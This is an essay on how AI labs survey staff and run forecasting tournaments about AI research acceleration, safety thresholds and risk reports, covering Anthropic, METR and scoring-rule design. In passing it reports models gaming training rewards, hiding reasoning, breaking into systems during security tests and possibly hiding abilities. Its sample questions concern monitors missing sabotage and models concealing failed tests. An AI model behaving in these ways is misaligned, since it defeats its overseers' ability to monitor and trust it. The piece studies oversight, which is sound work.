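*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses at length a later card, published in November, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The account mentions the index, the model's shortcomings and METR's testing, but not a staff survey.

| Model | What staff contributed | Result | Follow-up |
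|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 | 5 didn't choose the lowest option | Anthropic questioned those 5, then reported none |
| Mythos Preview | Survey of 18, and daily use | 1 said it could already replace an L4; 4 gave it 50% within three months | None |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Daily use | Not close to replacing researchers | No survey |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No survey in thezvi's account | Threshold not met by this model | No survey |

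Dropping a flawed survey is understandable, but the general impression that replaced it is harder to check. METR could criticise the survey because it had a title, a list of answers and a respondent count. With a general impression, an outsider can do little more than decide whether to trust the people who formed it.

### How much faster staff say they work

Anthropic has also asked staff how much AI speeds up their work. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a median speed-up of 2 times and an average of more than 3, according to the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. Wijk suspected these figures were inflated. In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate of 4 times their normal output with Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower.

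By October, staff were reporting even larger productivity gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers an 11-week METR investigation in which employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

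METR treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and that a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for a model to train, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. So staff could be roughly right about their own speedup and still give a very misleading idea of how quickly AI is progressing.

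Staff may well be wrong about their own work too. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since, so AI may no longer slow programmers down. But the trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, which is one reason METR doubts that staff surveys on this subject are well calibrated.

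Still, Anthropic's staff were right that AI was speeding up research, while some careful outsiders expected much less. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's forecast was specific enough to compare with the result, but staff estimates of personal productivity are never checked this way because nobody measures how productive the same people would have been without AI.

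### What safety frameworks require

Anthropic's policy now comes close to requiring forecasts. According to the stock market filing that thezvi quotes, the threshold for automated research applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" a given amount of acceleration. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, roughly a doubling, that probably comes from automating research.

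The day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it announced in an update to the filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A forecast had therefore settled one of the most important safety questions the company faces. But the filing doesn't specify how likely an outcome has to be before Anthropic "expects" it. If half its researchers thought a doubling had a 40% chance within a year and the other half thought 70%, it's unclear whether the company would expect one.

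Thezvi argues that Mythos 5.2 itself had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's benchmark index showed progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, and when Anthropic recalculated the figure 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more, so a doubling of the overall pace is hard to rule out. But the threshold counts only acceleration that comes from AI. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae, which would reduce 1.88 to about 1.7. On that guess, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 is therefore more defensible than thezvi allows, though the 80% is very uncertain.

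Earlier frameworks also called for forecasts of some kind. Anthropic's 2024 policy told its evaluators to informally forecast how much further training would improve a model's test results before the next round of tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed the company to forecasting how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used alert thresholds, which were test scores set low enough to give a warning before a model could become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Setting these thresholds sensibly requires an estimate of how fast models will improve. None of these provisions required anyone to check the forecasts afterwards.

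It's also unclear how firmly the current policy binds Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees it as a plan the company can change at any time. He thinks its most important parts are the risk reports Anthropic publishes every three to six months and the points at which senior leaders and the board can veto a big advance. If that's right, the quality of judgement in those reports matters more than the exact wording of a threshold.

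### What METR found lacking in the August risk report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers the danger that models pursue goals their developers don't want. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't sure Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

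A rating of "low" is also hard to check. Anthropic moved this risk from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into real systems during security tests. Two researchers could agree with that change even if one meant a move from 0.01% to 0.1% and the other meant 1% to 5%.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen much more internal data by then. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the speedup in research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

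Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the statement, in which McCandlish also defends Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence because publishing it might have shown competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

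Anthropic seems to have improved one part of its case. METR complained in the spring that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field without justifying this. For the August report, Anthropic consulted 31 specialists on areas such as computer chips, robotics, energy and biotechnology, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. These experts could have useful forecasting records in a few years if Anthropic wrote down their predictions with dates and probabilities.

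### Reports that staff doubt the strongest models are safe to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Axios had more than two dozen sources for the story, which Daily Sabah summarises in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources described models that learn to game their rewards in training and increasingly hide their reasoning. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

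IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher's prediction that models much smarter than people would be able to trick them. In response, Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when that was costly, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

The news story is good evidence that serious doubts exist and that some staff preferred to express them anonymously. But its two dozen sources can't show how common those doubts are at companies that employ thousands of people, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources may also disagree about the size of the risk, because "not safe to release" could mean a 2% chance of disaster to one of them and a 50% chance to another.

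David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October and publicly argued that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His resignation is more worrying than most because it suggests that the reports may not have conveyed how concerned some of their own writers were.

### Why labs should keep asking anyway

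A lab can use a survey to collect worries like these before they reach a reporter. A survey takes an afternoon, needs no software or prizes, and doesn't depend on the few people who enjoy forecasting. The lab can also ask for reasons, which may be more useful than the count. Respondents to the Mythos Preview survey reported that the model struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks, understand the organisation's priorities and check its own work. A lab can act on that list and see whether the weaknesses disappear in the next model.

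Some weaknesses in Anthropic's surveys are also easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either a "<1%" option or a space to enter any percentage. With those changes, a survey question about the next three months would need few further changes to be used in a forecasting tournament.

Surveys can also cover questions that a tournament can't score. Suppose a lab asks its researchers whether its strongest model would be safe to release, most say no, and the lab doesn't release it. Nobody will ever find out whether they were right, but the lab still benefited from asking.

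## Designing a competition for AI researchers

A lab can survey its researchers to learn what they think, but it needs to score their forecasts to learn whose judgement to trust. The scores are easy to calculate, but problems arise from the prizes, the questions, and the fact that the forecasters work for the company whose future they are forecasting. Most of these problems have a known remedy, but nearly every remedy makes something else worse.

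### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Suppose ten researchers all believe that a model has a 60% chance of passing a test, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person wins whenever the model passes, which is 60% of the time. Reporting 61% would work just as well. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, reporting 100% worsens the researcher's expected score, from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

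The other nine can work this out too. If everyone plays to win, the contest can settle with six people answering 100% and four answering 0%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize, and nobody can do better by switching. The individual forecasts are worthless and their median is 100%, but their average is still 60%.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. It also shows how a decision-maker can correct for this, but to apply the correction, a lab would have to guess how badly each researcher wants to win.

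Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, modelled both the games and his rivals' likely submissions. He then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", as quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

Asking more questions doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best forecaster can have a reason to give more moderate probabilities than they believe, however many questions there are. But it also finds that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is the better forecaster.

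Distortion may damage the combined forecast less than the individual ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and two co-authors in which a simple average of distorted forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public evidence, so their average is too cautious, and exaggeration offsets this. A lab could get the same benefit, and usable track records as well, by collecting honest forecasts and combining them better.

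### Lotteries and shared pots

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so some changes to a forecast make no difference to who wins. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasters have better odds. With n forecasters and one question, each person's chance of winning is

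1/n + (1/n) × (others' average Brier score − own Brier score)

These chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't affect the others' average score, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their own expected Brier score, which means reporting their true probability. In the example with ten researchers, reporting 60% gives a 10% chance of the prize and reporting 100% gives 8.4%. If there are several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances across them.

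The drawback is that the prize goes to someone almost at random. With 40 researchers, a perfect forecaster would have only a 5% chance of winning, even if everyone else were wrong about everything. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It will eventually pick the best forecaster if the questions are independent and there are enough of them. Twelve questions are too few, because the same perfect forecaster would have a better than 50% chance of winning no lotteries.

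*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lottery needs on the order of n log n questions to identify the best forecaster among n people, whereas an ordinary contest needs only log n if everyone is honest. With 40 people, the lottery therefore needs roughly 40 times as many questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) presents a compromise that needs far fewer questions than the lottery but makes people only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no serious competition that has used either method. Google's first market, which used a raffle, came close.

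A lab could also divide the money instead of holding a lottery. According to Witkowski and colleagues, organisers like a single prize because it attracts publicity and avoids many payments. Neither reason matters much to an employer that already pays everyone each month. With a $1,000 pot, the formula above gives the honest researcher $100 and the exaggerator an expected $84. Kilgour and Gerchak devised payments of this kind, which compare each forecaster with the average of the others, in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

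Dividing a fixed prize pot by forecasting score is fair, but a researcher who shares useful evidence improves colleagues' scores and loses money. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests rewarding explanations according to how much they improve other people's forecasts. For example, if a colleague reads a note and raises their forecast that a model will pass a test from 40% to 70%, and the model passes, their Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The note's writer gets credit for the 0.27 improvement. The organiser has to record everyone's forecast before and after each note, which is tedious.

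A public leaderboard brings back the reason to exaggerate, however forecasters are paid, because people will try to come first even if there is no prize. The lab should tell forecasters their own scores privately.

### Questions nobody can answer in time

Many of the questions that matter most to a lab will resolve too late to be useful, or never. Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used, avoids this problem by paying people for how accurately they predict other forecasters' answers. The organiser splits the forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and each person tries to predict the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to do careful work, the best strategy is to do careful work too.

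*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten outcomes that would be known within a month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the accuracy of their forecasts. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

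On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored on accuracy, −0.52 for the reciprocal group, which was scored on matching a panel's estimates, and −0.34 for the group with random prizes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 versus −0.61). People were about as accurate when they tried to match the panel as when they tried to match reality. But the panel consisted of people already known to be accurate, and a lab has no such panel for questions about its own unreleased models.

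In August 2020 the same researchers had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was nearly 379,000. Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

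Reciprocal scoring has a worse problem inside a lab, where it can reward researchers for hiding the information the lab most needs. Suppose a researcher has seen a safeguard fail in testing and believes there is an 80% chance of a serious incident, but expects the other team, which hasn't heard about the failure, to say 30%. The researcher would then expect to score best by also forecasting 30%.

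Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that someone on the other team will probably find the same information. If each person has a 10% chance of finding it, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, while a team of 20 will miss it 12% of the time. A team of any size will miss test results it doesn't have permission to see. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions on which everyone at the lab has the same evidence, such as how a very capable model would affect the economy, but not questions about secret test results. People at a lab also know each other, so two friends on different teams could agree on a number.

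### Early indicators

The other way to deal with a distant question is to replace it with questions that resolve sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends short-run indicators that are closely related to the distant outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information. It also describes conditional trees, in which forecasters say how the answer to an early question would change their answer to a later one.

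One of its example trees starts with whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. A tree that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series is useless, because the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

The paper proposes an Evidence Ratio for comparing candidate questions. The numerator is the gap between people's average forecasts of the distant outcome under the two possible answers. The denominator measures how much people disagree once they know the answer. It is the average of the two standard deviations, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a lab's researchers, on average, put the chance of a serious incident within five years at 20% if a safeguard fails a test this spring and 5% if it passes,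 with standard deviations of 8 and 4 points. The ratio is 15/6, or 2.5.

The ratio leaves out how likely each answer is, which can matter most. If the safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the researchers' overall estimate starts at 12.5%, and either result will move it by 7.5 points. If the chance of failing is only 2%, the estimate starts at 5.3% and the test will move it by about 0.6 points on average, although the Evidence Ratio is still 2.5. The AI sceptics' crux about models avoiding shutdown had this problem. The paper advises choosing early events that are reasonably likely, but a lab would have to check this separately.

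Indicators also depend on people being right about how the early event is connected to the later one, which nobody can check for a disaster that has never happened.

### When researchers or leaders can change the answer

An engineer who has forecast a 90% chance that a model will pass a test by 30 June may also run the test, and could make a pass more likely by trying a more favorable prompt, running the test a few more times, or asking for another week. The usual remedies are to fix the number of attempts in advance, have someone else run the test, and keep payments small. A lab can also record the testing team's forecasts without paying for them, but this gives the best-informed forecasters less reason to take the exercise seriously.

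Leaders can also change the outcome by acting on a forecast, as Google's did when a low prediction-market price on an executive hire prompted them to fix the search. A lab can avoid this by asking about something the decision can't affect. If it wants to know whether to build stronger safeguards, it can ask how the model will perform on a hacking test with all safeguards switched off. Building the safeguards won't change that result, so leaders can act on the forecast and still score it. However, the test measures only what the model can do, not whether anyone will get hurt.

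Conditional questions can mislead a lab that uses them to compare decisions. For example, if a lab asks how likely an incident is if it delays a release and how likely one is if it doesn't, the difference between the forecasts can make the riskier choice look safer.

Suppose half of a lab's models are risky, with a 20% chance of causing an incident if released on time, and half are fairly safe, with a 2% chance. A delay halves the risk for any model. The lab can usually tell which is which, so it delays 90% of the risky models and 10% of the safe ones. Among delayed models, the chance of an incident is

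0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%

and among those released on time it is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

Suppose a lab tends to delay its riskier models, and each delay halves the risk of an incident. An honest forecaster could still correctly report that incidents are more than twice as likely after a delay, because the forecast reflects which models the lab chooses to delay as well as what the delay does. A careless executive might conclude from it that delays are dangerous. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when they expect many deaths.

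One recommendation is to ask forecasters what would happen if the organisation adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The question then gives them no clue about why the organisation acted. But nobody can observe the answer, so the organiser has to use reciprocal scoring instead.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes another approach, which is to add the likely reasons for a decision as further conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human to forecast but not for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

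When a lab has no clear preference in a low-stakes decision, it could learn more by choosing at random. For example, if it can't decide which of two monitoring tools a team should use, it can pick one at random for each team and compare the results, since the choice won't depend on how risky the team is. It shouldn't use this method to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### Anonymity in a group of forty

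A researcher who thinks a safeguard will fail may not want the head of the project to know they said so. The standard remedy is for someone outside the project to keep the names private and pass on only the combined forecast and the written reasons. The drawback is that the leaders can't question the one person who seems to know something.

Anonymity is hard to maintain among 40 people who work together. If a comment mentions a problem with last night's run, everyone can guess which three people might have written it. A lab should also not publish averages for very small groups, because if it publishes the average of three forecasts, any two of the forecasters can share theirs and work out the third.

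Luck also mostly determines who wins a small contest. Srinivasan and colleagues propose getting more out of each question by scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate people in the rest of the group, rather than against the outcome. If a 5% event happens, someone who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. Scored against a good group's forecast of 4%, the same person has almost no error.

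The scoring method was tested on two past tournaments, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. In each, the new scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. The paper argues that the method should also encourage honesty, but doesn't prove this for the method as people would actually use it.

Pooling ordinary scores over several contests is safer for a lab than rushing to adopt this method. The method worked best when the comparison group was roughly the top 5% of forecasters, which in a group of 40 is two people. Like reciprocal scoring, it can also penalise someone for knowing a secret. If one researcher rightly says 95% while the best of the others say 30%, that researcher will score badly even if the event happens.

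### Who should write and judge the questions

The people who write and judge a lab's questions shouldn't also bet on them, as Schwarz did at Google. The question writer needs to know which decisions the lab's leaders face, and the judge must be willing to give answers the leaders won't like.

Questions about incidents need the most independence from the lab. If an AI agent gets into a system it wasn't supposed to use, the lab can call it a security breach, a misconfigured test or a near miss, and only one of those might count. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie has wished for an outsider to set up prediction markets on incidents at AI labs.

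An outsider has much less reason than an insider to decide that an incident doesn't count. But someone with no access to the lab can judge only the incidents that become public, not the near misses, which are more common and would produce scores much faster. A public market would also tempt staff to bet on inside information. Bringing an outside judge into the lab under a confidentiality agreement avoids both problems. The agreement should say that the lab can't overrule the judge, because a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review would make every answer of "no incident" hard to believe.

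Someone also has to reject questions that are dangerous to ask. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives the example of a reckless contest that asks which pathogens would be the most efficient to edit into weapons. A lab can ask participants whether a model will pass a biology test, but it shouldn't ask them to identify the step in making a weapon where the model would help most.

### AI forecasters

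A lab no longer needs people to get a good forecast from public information. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system came top, and it ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data. Alexander also cites the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters, linking to a September 2026 article in The Economist.

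Good Judgment thinks people are too excited about AI forecasting. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch points out that the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions two years before today's AI systems made theirs, and on completely different questions. He adds that Metaculus's expert forecasters, known as Pros, are not certified Superforecasters, and that no leaderboard measures whether the questions were worth asking. He has invited the leading labs to a contest with the same questions, timing and information for both sides, and says none has accepted.

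Hatch's complaint about the questions is fair, although his company sells human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn. Metaculus has already used its own experts in a contest similar to the one Hatch wants. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros and a team of the best AI forecasters answered the same 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the AI team had scored −20.03.

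Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system in that contest, so the AI team's near-tie was partly due to averaging. But the gap almost closed in a year, and the later results favour AI. A lab should assume that a handful of AI systems will do about as well as a panel of excellent outsiders, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

AI forecasters have weaknesses that matter to a lab. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

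### What staff still add

Researchers have private knowledge that an outside AI forecaster lacks. They may know that the latest training run went badly, or that the test everyone is forecasting has a grading bug. But on a question such as whether a rival will release a model by March, they may know nothing useful that isn't in the news, and the lab could save their time by not asking them.

An AI forecaster with access to a lab's internal documents and test logs would probably capture a lot of what the staff know, but not what nobody has written down, such as a researcher's suspicion that a good result was a fluke. A lab should also be careful about asking a model to forecast the results of that model's own safety tests. If the lab worries that the model hides its abilities, the model's forecast is poor evidence that it lacks them.

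Easy access to AI forecasts also creates a practical problem, because a busy researcher can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. If most of the 40 do this, the lab will mostly be averaging copies of one forecast, and the result will look like a consensus of experts. The researchers may also have sent a confidential question to another company.

The best fix is to get the AI forecast first and pay staff for improving on it. Suppose each question pays

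$10 + $10 × (AI's Brier score − own Brier score)

A researcher who copies the AI's forecast gets $10. If the AI forecasts 40% and a researcher who has seen early results correctly believes the probability is 85%, reporting 85% earns an expected $12.03. The extra $2.03 is $10 times the square of the gap between the two forecasts (0.45). As long as the AI never sees the staff's forecasts, nobody can influence its score, so researchers still maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe. Unlike a shared pot, this scheme doesn't penalise anyone for helping a colleague.

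### An illustrative design

This example describes a competition at an imaginary lab, with imaginary questions. The lab is training a new model, and 40 of its researchers take part. It uses a tournament rather than a market, partly because *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* reports that tournaments tend to be more accurate on questions lasting months and are better at identifying skilled forecasters. The contest opens on 11 January 2027, and the last questions close on 30 June.

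| Type | Question | Forecasters | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Will the new model, with safeguards off, solve at least 80% of a fixed hacking test by 31 March? | 25 with access to security tests | Whether to start building tighter access controls in February |
| Evaluation | Will novices using the model beat novices using a search engine by 20 points on a biology test by 30 April? | 12 with access to biology tests | Whether to hire outside biologists now |
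| Evaluation | Will the model finish at least half of 20 week-long research tasks without help by 31 May? | All 40 | Whether to begin the review of automated research early |
| Evaluation | Will outside testers get past the January version of the safeguards within 100 hours of work, by 30 April? | 20 with access to safeguard tests | How many engineers to move to safeguards |
| Evaluation | Will the January version of the monitoring system miss over 5% of planted sabotage attempts by 31 March? | 20 with access to safeguard tests | How many agent actions people should check by hand |
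| Incident | Will an AI agent enter a system it has no permission to use by 31 March? | All 40 | Whether agents keep live internet access |
| Incident | Will an audit find by 31 March that over 1% of January's agent runs went unmonitored? | All 40 | Whether more teams may use agents |
| Incident | Will there be at least three confirmed cases of a model hiding a failed test from its user by 30 April? | All 40 | How far to rely on models' reports of their own work |
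| Incident | Will an outsider publish a severe jailbreak of the lab's current public model by 31 March? | All 40 | How many people to keep on call |
| Competitor | Will a named rival release a model that beats the lab's best on a named public test by 31 March? | All 40 | Whether another month of testing would cost the lab its lead |
| Competitor | Will a named rival announce that a model has reached its capability threshold for biology by 30 June? | All 40 | Whether to propose shared biology tests |
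| Competitor | Will any model with downloadable weights match the lab's current model on a public hacking test by 30 June? | All 40 | Whether to warn the makers of widely used software |

An outside judge writes the final wording of the questions with whoever will make each decision. The wording covers what counts as "severe" and what happens if nobody runs a test in time. The judge gets a fixed fee, can't enter forecasts, and makes the final decision on every answer. Several questions concern a frozen January version, so the lab can improve its safeguards or monitoring immediately without changing the answers to those questions.

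Before the contest opens, the judge has several AI systems answer each question from public information and takes the median answer. The new model isn't one of these systems, and they all run on the lab's own computers so that confidential questions stay inside the lab. The judge repeats this every Monday and compares each day's staff forecasts with the latest AI forecast, so that staff don't earn money just for reading the news.

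Researchers forecast alone for the first four days, as Karger and colleagues' COVID-19 teams did. After that, people with access to a question can read others' reasons, without names, and change their own forecast. Only they and the leaders concerned can see the question or the combined forecast, and nobody may use either to bet elsewhere. Anyone who will run a test can forecast its result but can't be paid for that forecast.

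If everyone answers every question open to them, the judge will receive 397 first forecasts. At ten minutes each, these will take about 66 hours in total, or less than two weeks of one person's work. The lab will pay $3,970 if staff do no better than the AI, and it can't pay more than $7,940. Someone who forecast a 90% chance of the model passing a test when the AI forecast 40% would get $10 more if the model passed than if it failed, which is unlikely to tempt anyone to tamper with the result. That is also too little to get an honest forecast from a worried manager, so the lab has to rely on anonymity for that.

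On 29 January the leaders get a short report with the average staff forecast, the AI forecast, the range of staff opinion and the main reasons. They should look first at the questions where staff and AI disagree. If the AI gives the model a 35% chance of solving the hacking test and the 25 researchers with access say 75%, the researchers have probably seen evidence that the AI hasn't, and the leaders have two months to build tighter controls before the test is due. If the two forecasts match on all three competitor questions, the lab can leave questions of that kind to the AI next time.

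The question about agents entering forbidden systems is hard to score because the leaders can't ethically wait to find out the answer. If staff put the chance at 45%, the leaders should cut off the agents' internet access that afternoon. Nobody can then learn whether 45% was right, so the judge cancels the question and pays everyone who answered it a flat $10.
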